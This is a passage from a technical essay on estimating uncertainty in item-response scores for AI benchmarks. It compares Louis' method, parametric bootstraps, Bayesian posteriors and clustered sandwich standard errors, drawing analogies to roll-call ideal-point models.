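The weights and the item parameters still depend on each other. Seo and colleagues approximate the exact distribution with one in which all these quantities are independent, except that an item's intercept and slope may be correlated. Among such distributions, they choose the one closest to the exact distribution by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. This variational approximation, called mean-field, is the only approximation in the fitting.

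Under it, every update has a formula. Let t_i be the column (1, θ_i), let S be the 2 × 2 covariance matrix of the item parameters, and let E be an average over the approximating distribution. Each weight w_ij follows PG(1, γ_ij), where

γ_ij² = E[(α_j + β_j θ_i)²],

and its mean is w̄_ij = tanh(γ_ij/2)/(2γ_ij). Each item's intercept and slope follow a normal distribution with covariance V_j and mean m_j:

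V_j = (S⁻¹ + Σ_i w̄_ij t_i t_iᵀ)⁻¹

m_j = V_j Σ_i (y_ij − ½) t_i.

Each system that answers an item adds a term to the sum inside V_j, which makes the item's parameters more certain. In the earlier example of four systems with known slopes, the intercept variance starts at 0.25, a precision of 4. Each system adds about ¼ to the precision, so it rises to 5 and the variance falls to 0.2. With 134 systems, the variance would fall to 0.027.

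The ability update comes from the gradient that Seo and colleagues give in their appendix. With the weights and item parameters treated as known, the gradient for system i is

Σ_j { (y_ij − ½)β_j − w_ij(α_j β_j + θ_i β_j²) }.

Averaging over the approximating distribution, setting the result to zero and solving for θ_i gives

θ_i = Σ_j { (y_ij − ½)E[β_j] − w̄_ij E[α_j β_j] } / Σ_j w̄_ij E[β_j²].

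The update printed in the main text of the May 2026 version omits the w̄_ij in front of E[α_j β_j]. Because w̄_ij is at most ¼, this gives the term at least four times its proper weight. On the 400 items with α = −1 and β = 2, a system with ability 1 gets about 292 right, and w̄ is 0.231. The correct formula keeps the ability estimate at 0.998, while the printed one moves it to 2.66. The published estimates recover the true positions well, which suggests that the error is only in the text, but any code written from the paper needs to include w̄_ij.

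The last update sets the spread of the item parameters to their average square:

S = (1/J) Σ_j (V_j + m_j m_jᵀ).

In each round, Seo and colleagues make one pass through the weights and items, then update the abilities and the spread. They repeat this until the estimates converge. Because of the mean-field approximation, each round increases a lower bound on the log-likelihood rather than the log-likelihood itself. The gap between the bound and the log-likelihood is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the estimates are close to the maximum likelihood estimates when the approximation is good.

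### The Louis step

Louis' method needs the complete-data curvature and the variance of the complete-data gradient. Differentiating the gradient again and reversing the sign gives Σ_j w_ij β_j², with no terms linking one system to another. Its average is

Σ_j w̄_ij E[β_j²].

The gradient varies because both the weights and the item parameters are unseen. With v_ij for the variance of w_ij, the amount to subtract for system i is

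Σ_j Var[(y_ij − ½)β_j − w̄_ij(α_j β_j + θ_i β_j²)] + Σ_j v_ij E[(α_j β_j + θ_i β_j²)²].

The first sum comes from the items and the second from the weights. The covariance between two systems has only an item part, which is the covariance of their bracketed terms, because all systems share the same items but each cell has its own weight.

When the item parameters are known, the first sum disappears and the second cancels exactly what the weights added. For example, for an item with α = −1 and β = 2 and a system of ability 1, the complete-data information is 4 × 0.231 = 0.924. Subtracting 0.138 for the variance of the weight leaves 0.786, which is also the item information given by the direct formula.

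These variances contain products of up to four normal variables. Exact formulas exist but are cumbersome, so Seo and colleagues draw many samples of the item parameters and average over them. They also simplify the variance to a mean square, which is valid because the average gradient is zero at the final estimate. The printed ability update would make this step invalid too, because it does not bring the average gradient to zero.

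The full formula now requires inverting A − B C⁻¹ Bᵀ, but Seo and colleagues leave out the second term in all their results and invert A alone. They report that the omitted term is close to zero and hardly changes the standard errors.

Leaving it out means treating S as known, which saves time and also supplies the constraint on the scale that the exact matrix needs to be invertible. Omitting the entries can have this effect even when they are tiny. The resulting standard errors therefore describe positions on a scale whose zero and unit come from the spread of the items. A leaderboard that sets its scale by two reference systems, as Epoch AI does, would have to convert these standard errors using the whole covariance matrix.

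Anyone who wants the full formula should also derive C again, because the appendix gives the gradient for the intercept variance as a sum of two negative terms, which can never be zero. If intercepts and slopes are uncorrelated and s is the intercept variance, the correct gradient is −J/(2s) + Σ_j α_j²/(2s²), which is zero when s equals the average squared intercept.

### The shape of benchmark tables

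The Stanford AIMS Lab has collected response matrices from dozens of benchmarks. The table compares some of them with the roll-call data from the 112th US House that Seo and colleagues use, and with one suite from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The last two columns give the number of unknowns before any constraint on the scale.

| Data | Respondents | Items | Items per respondent | Unknowns, fixed items | Unknowns, random items |
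|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US House, 112th Congress | 395 | 1,455 | 3.7 | 3,305 | 398 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 134 | 500 | 3.7 | 1,134 | 137 |
| LiveCodeBench | 72 | 1,055 | 14.7 | 2,182 | 75 |
| WebArena | 14 | 812 | 58 | 1,638 | 17 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48 | 12,257 | 255 | 24,562 | 51 |
| IFEval, Open LLM Leaderboard | 2,211 | 541 | 0.2 | 3,293 | 2,214 |

The ratio of systems to items in SWE-bench Verified is almost exactly the ratio of legislators to roll calls in the House. LiveCodeBench has even fewer systems per item, though some of its results are missing. WebArena, which tests agents on web tasks, is more like a small chamber. Its fourteen systems provide little information about any one item, so a standard error that treats the item parameters as known is least defensible there.

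IFEval, a test of following instructions, does not fit the pattern. It is one of six suites in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026), which analyses 2,211 systems. The suites have between 541 and 12,032 items, and four of them have fewer items than systems. With so many systems, the item parameters are nearly known, so the correction for their uncertainty is small. The argument from the shape of the data is therefore strongest for agent benchmarks and other expensive tests, where few systems have results.

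Louis' method could also fill a gap in the work of Qu and colleagues, whose method gives no standard errors and who name error bounds as future work. They fit a 2PL model with non-negative slopes, and their algorithm runs 41 to 86 times faster than the quickest alternative. mirt, a widely used program that fits item response models by EM, failed to converge on four of their six suites. Their method also estimates a separate intercept and slope for every item, so it is subject to the incidental parameters problem when there are few systems.

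Treating items as random may also help with convergence. Qu and colleagues attribute mirt's failures to badly behaved data, and near-constant answers are a common cause of such problems. If every system solves a problem, a fixed intercept has no finite best value. In Seo and colleagues' model, the intercept's normal distribution keeps the estimate finite.

### Slopes that should not average zero

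The most important change is to the normal distribution of the item parameters. Seo and colleagues centre it on zero, which is right for votes. Any motion to pass could instead be worded as a motion to reject, which would swap the yeas and nays and reverse the signs of α_j and β_j. A distribution centred on zero gives the reversed item the same probability as the original, so the estimated ideal points do not depend on the wording.

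On a benchmark the same property is a defect. Swapping right and wrong for every system on one question would leave the likelihood unchanged, so the scores would not change either. The answer key would matter only in the last step, when the analyst decides which end of the scale represents high ability. Until then, the scores depend only on patterns of agreement between systems, and the fact that right answers are a sign of ability is not used.

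It also overstates the uncertainty about the items. Suppose the slopes on a benchmark have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5. A distribution centred on zero needs a variance of 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5 to fit them, and it then implies that half the slopes are negative. If the answers alone put one item's slope at 1.5 with a standard error of 0.6, this distribution pulls the slope down to 1.31 and leaves a standard deviation of 0.56. A distribution with the right centre would keep the slope at 1.5 and reduce the standard deviation to 0.38. The difference shrinks as more systems answer. Seo and colleagues' simulations use slopes drawn around zero or estimated from real votes, so they don't show how far this would distort the standard errors on a benchmark.

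The repair is simple. Give the distribution a mean μ, a pair of numbers for the average intercept and slope, and change the item and spread updates to

m_j = V_j (S⁻¹μ + Σ_i (y_ij − ½) t_i)

S = (1/J) Σ_j { V_j + (m_j − μ)(m_j − μ)ᵀ },

with μ equal to the average of the m_j. Everything else stays as it was, apart from two more entries in the list of unknowns. Requiring the average slope to be positive settles the direction of the scale. Single slopes can still be negative, but with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5 only about one in 700 would be. Ruling them out altogether, as Qu and colleagues do, would mean giving up the normal distribution and with it the simple item update, as well as a useful check on the answer key.

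### Guessing

The 2PL curve falls to zero for very weak systems, but nobody scores zero on a multiple-choice test for long. MMLU-Pro offers ten options per question, so blind guessing succeeds about a tenth of the time. Educational testers handle this with a third parameter c, the chance of success by guessing:

p = c + (1 − c)σ(α + βθ).

Guessing makes right answers less informative. The information from an item becomes (1 − c)β²σ²(1 − σ)/p, where σ is short for σ(α + βθ). For an item with α = −1 and β = 2, raising c from 0 to 0.1 lowers the information from 1.00 to 0.82 for a system whose ability equals the item's difficulty of 0.5, from 0.79 to 0.56 for a system of ability 0, and by almost half for one of ability −0.5. A 2PL analysis with the same α and β would therefore give weak systems standard errors that are too small. Guessing hardly affects the strongest systems or most coding benchmarks,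 where a program that passes all its tests is seldom a lucky guess.

The Pólya–Gamma identity does not apply to this curve directly, but the analyst can add another unseen variable for each right answer, recording whether the system knew the answer or guessed. Given that variable, the logistic part has its usual form and the identity applies to it. Louis' method then subtracts the information lost because the guesses are unobserved. The method does not provide an estimate of c, which is difficult to obtain when few systems are weak enough to guess.

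### Repeated attempts

Evaluators often run a system several times on the same question because its answers vary. LiveCodeBench's entries are success rates instead of 0s and 1s. The entries for CRUXEval, which tests how well a system predicts what code will do, come from ten samples per question.

A general form of the identity covers this case. If a system succeeds *a* times in *n* attempts, *a* − *n*/2 replaces *y* − ½, and the weight follows PG(*n*, γ), whose mean is *n* times the mean for a single attempt. The updates otherwise stay the same. The analyst needs the counts as well as the success rate, because a rate of 80% over ten attempts gives more information than the same rate over five.

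This version assumes that the attempts are independent once ability and the item parameters are known, which is hard to believe. Different questions will suit different systems, even those of equal ability, and a system that has solved a problem once will probably solve it again. In the extreme case, a system always succeeds or always fails on a given question, so nine further attempts add no information, but treating them as independent would still divide the standard error by √10, or about 3.2.

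If two attempts by the same system at the same question have correlation ρ after allowing for ability and the item, then n attempts carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten attempts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, so the standard error is 26% lower than with a single attempt. It would be 68% lower if the attempts were independent.

One way to allow for this is to add a term u_ij to α_j + β_j θ_i for each pair of system and question, with u_ij drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The exponent in the Pólya–Gamma identity stays quadratic, so we can treat u_ij as part of the unseen data and give it its own normal update. Repeated attempts at the same question make the size of these terms measurable. With a single attempt per question, a system that happens to suit a question looks the same as one that was lucky, and the ordinary 2PL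 curve accounts for both by becoming slightly flatter.

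## The case for bootstraps and Bayesian posteriors

Louis' method calculates uncertainty from the curvature of the likelihood at its peak. The main alternatives, the parametric bootstrap and Bayesian analysis, use simulation. The parametric bootstrap refits the model to simulated tables of answers. Bayesian analysis combines the likelihood with a prior distribution, which describes what values are plausible before seeing the data, to get a posterior distribution. A program then draws many sets of scores from the posterior. Both take longer than inverting a matrix, but they don't require the errors to be normal, and they give the uncertainty of anything that depends on the scores, including ranks.

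### The bootstrap in the Senate

For 100 legislators and 500 roll calls, NOMINATE has 1,101 unknowns in one dimension: 100 ideal points, 1,000 policy positions and a parameter for the overall noise. In two dimensions it has 2,202. Inverting an information matrix of that size was impractical in the early 2000s, so NOMINATE reported errors that treated the roll calls as known. Lewis and Poole (2004), in *Measuring Bias and Uncertainty in Ideal Point Estimates via the Parametric Bootstrap*, used the bootstrap to avoid inverting the matrix. A laptop can now invert a 1,101-row matrix in about a second, so this reason for using the bootstrap no longer applies. But NOMINATE also holds the most extreme legislators at −1 and +1, and the curvature of the likelihood is a poor guide to uncertainty at such a boundary.

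Lewis and Poole first fitted the model to the real votes and computed the probability of each choice a legislator made. They then simulated a new set of votes, keeping each choice with its fitted probability and switching it otherwise. Absences stayed blank. They refitted the model to the simulated votes, repeated the simulation and refitting 1,000 times, and measured how far the new ideal points typically fell from the original ones.

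For the 90th Senate, which sat in 1967 and 1968, the standard errors on the first dimension were between 0.03 and 0.08, on a scale from −1 to +1. Charles Goodell, who joined the Senate in September 1968 and cast only 31 usable votes, was an exception, with a much larger error. Standard errors calculated as if the roll calls were known were about half as large as the bootstrap errors. Part of the difference probably comes from the scale, because chance errors in the positions of the two senators at its ends shift everyone else's estimated position.

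A bootstrap can also reveal bias, which curvature can't. In the earlier example of two systems, estimating a separate intercept for each question turned a true gap of 1 into a fitted gap of about 2. Refitting tables simulated from that fit, where the gap is 2, gives about 4, so the analyst can see the doubling without knowing the true gap. Halving the original estimate corrects it, but the usual correction, subtracting the apparent bias of 2, would give a gap of zero. Lewis and Poole found very little bias with 101 senators.

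Imai and colleagues added this bootstrap to their fast EM algorithm because EM gives no standard errors and those from a variational approximation are often too small. For most members of the 112th House, the bootstrap standard errors were only slightly smaller than those from a Bayesian analysis. They also treated their estimates as the true values, simulated 1,000 tables from them, and ran 100 bootstrap refits on each. In these simulations, the bootstrap standard errors were much too small for members with many missing votes. This is a concern for leaderboards, where a new system may have results on only a few benchmarks.

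The bootstrap standard error also has random error of its own, about 7% with 100 refits and about 2% with 1,000.

### Ranks and the median senator

Lewis and Poole measured the uncertainty in a senator's rank by ranking all the senators in each simulated fit and taking the range that contained the middle 95% of that senator's ranks. In the 105th Senate, the ranks were most certain at the two extremes and in the centre, and least certain in the middle of each party, where many senators have similar positions and few roll calls separate them.

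They also counted how often each senator was the median. The table compares the bootstrap for NOMINATE, the bootstrap for a model with quadratic utility, and the Bayesian model of Clinton, Jackman and Rivers.

| Senator | NOMINATE, bootstrap | Quadratic, bootstrap | Quadratic, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins | 60% | 73% | 61% |
| D'Amato | 24% | 20% | 30% |
| Snowe | 16% | 7% | 9% |
| Chafee | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

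Only the last column gives the probability that each senator was the median. The bootstrap columns show how often each senator would come out as the median if the fitted model were true.

It can be easier to estimate where the median senator stands than to tell which senator is the median. In the NOMINATE fits, the median's position had a standard error of 0.04, compared with an average of 0.059 for individual senators, because when one candidate for the median moves away, another takes their place. A stronger example comes from the 106th Senate, where Clinton and colleagues found that 22 senators had a noticeable chance of being the 33rd from the left, whose vote can decide whether a presidential veto stands, yet that senator's position was quite certain. The same can happen at the top of a leaderboard, where evaluators may know how capable the best system is without knowing which system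 it is.

An analyst can get these results from the full covariance matrix that Louis' method provides, but not from a single standard error per respondent. The analyst draws sets of scores from a normal distribution with those covariances and ranks each set. This works well when the errors are close to normal.

Posterior probabilities can also be easier to interpret than intervals. CAISI's scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini differ by 51 ± 54 points if their errors are independent. If those figures described a posterior, there would be about a 97% probability that DeepSeek V4 Pro is the more capable model. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a toolkit of non-Bayesian methods, acknowledges that people tend to misread confidence intervals as giving this kind of probability.

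### What a Bayesian sampler returns

Clinton and colleagues had a more basic objection to the older standard errors. Each new bill adds its own unknowns, so the usual theory behind inverting the information matrix doesn't apply. Seo and colleagues avoid this incidental parameters problem by averaging over the items, while Clinton and colleagues use the posterior, which doesn't depend on a large sample. If the model and the prior are right, the only approximation comes from the finite number of draws.

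Their sampler treats the difference in utility behind each vote as another unknown, and repeats three steps:

1. It draws a utility difference for every vote, positive for a yea and negative for a nay.
2. For each roll call, it regresses these differences on the ideal points and draws an intercept and slope.
3. For each legislator, it regresses the differences, adjusted for the intercepts, on the slopes and draws an ideal point.

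Successive draws are similar, so Clinton and colleagues usually run 50,000 to 500,000 cycles and keep between 250 and 1,000 well-spaced draws. Each draw contains a complete set of ideal points and roll-call parameters.

The spread of these draws includes the uncertainty about the items. For respondent i, the posterior variance is

Var(θ_i | y) = E[Var(θ_i | items, y) | y] + Var(E[θ_i | items, y] | y).

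The first term is roughly the squared standard error from treating the items as known. The second term measures how much the estimated ability moves as the item parameters vary over their plausible values. In the earlier example of four systems and 100 items, with a flat prior on ability, the terms are 0.01 and 0.000625. Their sum, 0.010625, equals the variance from Louis' method because the errors in this example are close to normal.

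In harder cases, a posterior can account for more uncertainty. Seo and colleagues treat the spread of the item parameters as known when they compute standard errors, but a Bayesian analyst can put a prior on that spread and let it vary between draws. The draws also show when the posterior for an ability has a long tail on one side, which a symmetric interval cannot show.

The spread may also include uncertainty that doesn't affect comparisons. In Lewis and Poole's comparison for the 105th Senate, the average posterior standard deviation was 0.073. It fell to 0.043 when they shifted each draw so that the senators' mean position was zero. The difference came from uncertainty about the location of the scale, which moves all the senators together.

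### Nearly perfect scores

The prior matters most when a system gets nearly everything right. Suppose a system answers all 400 items correctly, and every item has α = −1 and β = 2. A system of ability 3 would do this about 7% of the time, so the true ability is probably not much lower than 3. But abilities of 5 and 6 would both almost always produce a perfect score, so the data can't distinguish them. Maximum likelihood therefore gives no finite estimate.

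With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the posterior has a mean of 3.37 and a standard deviation of 0.39. Doubling the prior's standard deviation changes these to 4.27 and 0.83. Both results are finite, but the upper end of each posterior comes almost entirely from the prior, so evaluators should report how the result changes with the prior.

A bootstrap without a prior fails when a system gets all or nearly all of the questions right. A perfect score makes the fitted ability infinite, so every simulated answer is right and the apparent uncertainty is zero. If the system gets 399 of 400 questions right, about 37% of its simulated rows are still perfect, and refitting those gives no finite estimate. Adding a prior to the refits solves this, as does a weighted likelihood estimate, which *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses to keep scores finite at the extremes.

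A prior can also bring in outside information. Bailey (2001), in *Ideal Point Estimation with a Small Number of Votes*, used facts such as party membership to help estimate ideal points from few votes. An evaluator could similarly base the prior for an AI system on the scores of earlier systems from the same developer. This would help if the new system is similar to them, but it would understate a sudden improvement.

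### Uses on AI evaluations

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present the UK AI Security Institute's framework for Bayesian evaluation, which uses hierarchical models. In these models, related results, such as scores on several coding benchmarks, share information through a common distribution. In one example, they analysed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The posterior mean accuracy was 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (95% interval 83% to 85%).

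They say ordinary error bars are much narrower than these intervals, but they compare a single standard error with a 95% interval. Ordinary 95% intervals would be 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, almost the same as theirs. The hierarchical model makes more difference to the overall score. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, because most questions are about reasoning, whereas their overall estimate lies midway between the two domains. That difference comes from giving the domains equal weight, which an evaluator could also do without Bayesian methods.

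The prior in this example would have had far more influence on a small data set. Under it, the domains were expected to differ by only about 0.1 on the logistic scale, but they turned out to be 1.8 apart, and thousands of answers outweighed the prior. With 20 answers per domain and a between-domain standard deviation of 0.1, each domain's estimate would give about 95% of the weight to the shared average. Luettgau and colleagues recommend their framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where the choice of prior therefore needs particular care.

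They also treat two systems as equivalent when the wider of their intervals contains the narrower one. This is risky because a system with little data has a wide interval, which may contain almost any other system's interval. The posterior distribution of the difference between the two systems would show whether the gap is small or just poorly measured.

Luettgau and colleagues' third example is a better argument for the approach. It covers 11,650 attempts by four systems at the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task at each setting. On most tasks, nearly all attempts succeeded or nearly all failed, so repeated attempts added little information. They gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a shared distribution, and found that this model fitted better than one that treated attempts as independent. Their model is simpler than the 2PL model because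 it has no separate slope for each task.

Official US guidance uses a related model without priors. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) treat the questions as random draws and fit the model to results from 22 systems on three benchmarks. They distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, their model gives narrower confidence intervals for the wider population than a simple average does on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. This precision depends on additional assumptions about the data.

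The same distinction affects how to run a bootstrap. Lewis and Poole kept the roll-call parameters fixed when they simulated votes, so their bootstrap measures chance variation on the same roll calls. To include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, an evaluator also has to draw new item parameters for each simulated table.

*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) applies the parametric bootstrap to AI evaluation. Its method combines many cheap ratings from automated judges with a small number of human ratings. It first uses the automated ratings to estimate a set of numbers describing each system and prompt, then uses the human ratings to estimate how people weigh those numbers. The paper's simpler intervals treat the first-stage estimates as exact, much like the old NOMINATE standard errors. Its bootstrap intervals also include the first-stage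 uncertainty, and the paper uses simulations to study when each version is accurate. With as little as 10% of the human ratings, the method recovered the rankings of systems within categories of prompts.

### Computing time

A bootstrap takes as long as one fit multiplied by the number of refits. For the 102nd House, Imai and colleagues ran 100 refits in just under a minute, while the Bayesian sampler took more than 2.5 hours. On a desktop computer of the early 2000s, Clinton and colleagues ran half a million cycles on the 106th Senate's 58,156 votes in just over three hours. The SWE-bench Verified table, with 134 systems and 500 problems, is slightly larger than the Senate's.

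Newer samplers need far fewer cycles. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses four runs of 2,000 cycles and discards the first half of each. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) uses a quicker approximation that fits a normal distribution to part of the posterior, but this again relies on curvature.

Even a few hours of computing usually adds little to the cost of a single evaluation. Luettgau and colleagues note that running one task on some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. Speed matters more when a leaderboard refits its scores after every release, or when researchers need thousands of fits to test a method.

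### The fitted model is still assumed to be true

Simulation doesn't protect against a wrong model. The parametric bootstrap draws every answer independently from the fitted probabilities, so its simulated tables lack any dependence that the model leaves out. The posterior uses the same likelihood, so it misses that dependence too. Suppose that the 400 items with α = −1 and β = 2 are really 200 questions, each included twice, and that a system always gives the same answer to both copies. For a system of ability 1, Louis' method, the bootstrap and the posterior with a weak prior would all give a standard error of about 0.056, when the correct figure is 0.080. A bootstrap that resamples whole groups of related items can avoid this error, but only if the groups are known.

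Clinton and colleagues had a similar problem with the 105th Senate. Their standard model found no overlap between the ideal points of Democrats and Republicans. They added a term for influences that affect only one party's votes, assuming it was zero on lopsided roll calls. The term was clearly different from zero on 93 of the 277 close votes. In the new fit, John Breaux, the most conservative Democrat, had about the same ideal point as the most liberal Republicans, Arlen Specter and James Jeffords. Drawing more samples from the standard model would not have revealed this overlap.

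## The case for standard errors that allow the model to be wrong

Louis' method, the parametric bootstrap and the posterior all miss the effect of duplicated questions because they use the fitted model to calculate how much the answers vary. A sandwich standard error uses the data instead. The argument for using one on benchmarks is that error bars should stay roughly right even though no single curve describes exactly how AI systems succeed and fail.

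### The sandwich formula

Suppose the data consist of K independent units, such as the questions on a test, and let g_k(φ) be unit k's contribution to the gradient of the log-likelihood. The estimate φ̂ is the value at which these contributions sum to zero. As the data grow, φ̂ approaches a fixed value φ*. This is the true value if the model is right, and otherwise the value at which the model comes closest to the process that produced the data.

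Near φ*, the gradient is almost a straight line with slope −H, where H is the observed information. This gives

0 = Σ_k g_k(φ̂) ≈ Σ_k g_k(φ*) − H(φ̂ − φ*),

and therefore

φ̂ − φ* ≈ H⁻¹ Σ_k g_k(φ*).

H hardly changes from one data set to the next, so the spread of the estimate comes from the sum. If V is the variance of that sum, then

**Var(φ̂) ≈ H⁻¹ V H⁻¹.**

The formula is called a sandwich because V is between two copies of H⁻¹. Because the units are independent, the analyst can estimate V by summing g_k g_kᵀ over all units, with φ̂ in place of φ*.

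Louis' method computes H and uses H⁻¹ as the variance. The sandwich variance, H⁻¹VH⁻¹, reduces to H⁻¹ when the model is right. For one parameter, the observed information is G² − f″(y)/f(y), where G is the gradient, f is the model's probability density for the data, and f″ is its second derivative with respect to the parameter. If the data come from f, the average of f″(y)/f(y) is the integral of f″(y), which is zero because f(y) integrates to 1 whatever the parameter is. The average of H is then the average of G², which is V, so the sandwich becomes H⁻¹. If the data come from another distribution, f(y) does not cancel, so the average of f″(y)/f(y) need not be zero and H can differ from V.

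The sandwich formula corrects for duplicated questions only if the analyst knows which questions belong together. In the earlier test of 200 questions that each appear twice, H is 400 × 0.786, or about 315. If the analyst treats all 400 answers as separate units, V is also about 315, and the standard error is 0.056, the same as with Louis' method. If the analyst treats each pair of copies as one unit and adds their two contributions before squaring, each pair adds 4 × 0.786 to V. V is then about 629, and the standard error is √629/315, or 0.080.

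A sandwich standard error can also correctly measure the spread of an estimate that is wrong. In the earlier example of two systems, fitting a separate intercept for each question turned a true gap of 1 into a fitted gap of about 2. With 400 questions that only one system gets right, the fitted gap has a standard deviation of 0.23 over repeated tests. The inverse curvature gives a standard error of 0.16, while the sandwich, with each question as a unit, gives the correct 0.23. But the 95% interval based on the sandwich, about 1.6 to 2.4, still excludes the true gap.

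### Takayama and Shimizu's estimator

Takayama and Shimizu (2026) had a practical reason to use a sandwich estimator in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. They wanted to fit a single 2PL model to two kinds of benchmark record. Some records show only whether a system was right, while others show the probability that the system gave to the correct option, which contains more information.

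A probability such as 0.7 can replace the 0 or 1 in the log-likelihood. The gradient depends on the response only through y_ij − p_ij, so it still averages zero as long as the probability has the same mean as the right-or-wrong answer it replaces. But the probability varies less than a right-or-wrong answer with that mean, so the curvature no longer equals the variance of the gradient, and inverting the curvature gives the wrong standard error.

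Their method estimates every ability, slope and intercept together, alternating between the systems and the items. The curvature matrix H covers all of these parameters and has no inverse until two constraints fix the scale. Takayama and Shimizu therefore divide the data into K clusters, meaning groups of responses that may depend on one another, and solve a pair of equations for each cluster:

H u_k + Cᵀ v_k = g_k

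C u_k = 0.

Here g_k is the cluster's contribution to the gradient, C contains the derivatives of the constraints, and v_k makes the constraints hold. The solution u_k is approximately how far cluster k moved the estimates. The covariance matrix is then

K/(K − 1) × Σ_k u_k u_kᵀ,

which is the sandwich formula with the constraints built in and a small correction for a limited number of clusters.

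The clusters depend on which standard errors the analyst wants. For abilities, each cluster is one item, with every system's answers to it. These standard errors allow any dependence between systems on the same item, such as two fine-tuned versions of one base model making the same mistakes, but they assume that different items are independent. For item parameters, each cluster is one system, with all of its answers. These standard errors allow any dependence between a system's answers to different items, but they assume that different systems are independent.

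Repeated attempts at a question also belong to the same cluster. If a system gives the same answer ten times, H is ten times as large and V is a hundred times as large, so the ability's standard error is the same as with one attempt.

Takayama and Shimizu tested the standard errors on simulated data. For item errors, they used 100 items and between 25 and 1,000 respondents; for ability errors, 100 respondents and between 25 and 1,000 items. They simulated each setting 100 times and computed bootstrap errors from 200 resamples of each simulated data set. They ran these tests for right-or-wrong answers, for probabilities, for respondents split evenly between the two, and for respondents with both kinds of record. In every case, the sandwich errors and the bootstrap errors closely matched the actual spread of the estimates. With 100 or more respondents or items, the errors shrank in proportion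 to one over the square root of that number.

The right-or-wrong simulations are weak evidence for the sandwich standard errors, because those data follow the 2PL model exactly and ordinary curvature-based standard errors should do about as well. The simulations with probabilities are a better test. When the chance of success is one half, a simulated probability has a variance of 0.0121, compared with 0.25 for a right-or-wrong answer. Curvature-based standard errors would then be about 4.5 times as large as they should be, and the sandwich corrects this.

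None of the simulations tests dependence between questions, because Takayama and Shimizu drew every response independently given the abilities and item parameters they had generated. They warn that related systems and dependent items can violate their assumptions, and that clustering does not remove dependence between clusters. They also compare root-mean-square errors over all the parameters, which could hide standard errors that are too small for some systems and too large for others. They note that the classical theory of the sandwich estimator does not guarantee that it works well when the number of item parameters grows with the test.

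They then applied the method to MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. They combined probabilities from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard with right-or-wrong records from Stanford's HELM project for the 22 systems that appear in both. When they fitted each subject separately, 3,697 questions had an estimated slope of exactly zero, the lowest value allowed. The standard errors are calculated as if this set of questions were fixed, so they omit the possibility that another sample would produce a different set. Sandwich standard errors have the same problem as Louis' method at the edge of the parameter range.

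A better standard error does not make the estimate more precise. When Takayama and Shimizu added respondents with right-or-wrong answers to 100 respondents with probabilities, the item estimates at first became less accurate, because the fit gave the noisier answers the same weight as the precise ones.

### A clustered version of Louis' method

Louis' method already produces most of the quantities required for a sandwich estimator. The combination below is assembled here from published parts, and neither Seo and colleagues nor Takayama and Shimizu propose or test it.

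Seo and colleagues average over the item parameters separately for each item, so their likelihood is a product with one factor per item. The gradient of its logarithm is then a sum with one term per item. By Fisher's identity, each term is the average complete-data gradient for that item. For system i and item j it is

g_ij = (y_ij − ½)E[β_j] − w̄_ij(E[α_j β_j] + θ_i E[β_j²]).

The correct ability update sets the sum of these terms over all items to zero. A sandwich uses the same terms before they are summed:

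1. Fit the model, and keep the terms for each item as a vector g_j with one entry per system.
2. Sort the items into G groups that could share some influence, such as problems from the same code repository, and add up the vectors within each group to get s_1, …, s_G.
3. Compute V = G/(G − 1) × Σ s_g s_gᵀ, where the sum runs over the groups.
4. Compute A⁻¹ V A⁻¹, where A is the information matrix for the abilities from Louis' method.

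The diagonal entries of the result are the variances of the capability scores, and the other entries are the covariances needed to compare systems. If the model is right and the items are independent, V is close to A, so the result is close to A⁻¹. Step 4 uses only A, so this version treats the spread of the item parameters as known. Seo and colleagues' full formula also allows for uncertainty in that spread. The clustered version takes almost no extra computing time, so an analyst can try several groupings after a single fit.

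The variational approximation complicates the choice of A. In the general theory of the sandwich, A is the curvature of whatever function the estimates maximise, which for Seo and colleagues is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Louis' method instead approximates the curvature of the log-likelihood itself. The two curvatures are close only when the variational approximation is good.

In *Evaluating Parameter Uncertainty in the Poisson Lognormal Model with Corrected Variational Estimators*, Batardière, Chiquet and Mariadassou (2024) faced the same issue in a model for counts, such as gene-activity measurements from single cells. They derived a sandwich for the variational estimates and compared it with a variational version of Fisher information. In their simulations, the sandwich performed well on coverage, which is how often the intervals contain the true value. Their result supports computing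 the curvature of the bound as a check, although their model is quite different from a 2PL model with unseen items.

### How many groups a sandwich needs

The estimate of V comes from the variation between groups, so its accuracy depends on the number of groups, not the number of questions. If the sums for the G groups are about equally variable and roughly normal, the standard error has a relative random error of about 1/√(2(G − 1)). That is 10% with 50 groups and 21% with the 12 repositories of SWE-bench Verified.

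Having few groups also limits the rank of the covariance matrix. The group sums add up to zero, so 12 groups give a matrix of rank 11 at most. With 134 systems, some weighted combinations of the scores would appear to have no error. The variance of one score, or of the gap between two scores, may still be useful, but an analyst could not safely use this matrix to simulate the rankings of all the systems.

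Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. It puts the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% when there are 11 to 20 clusters.

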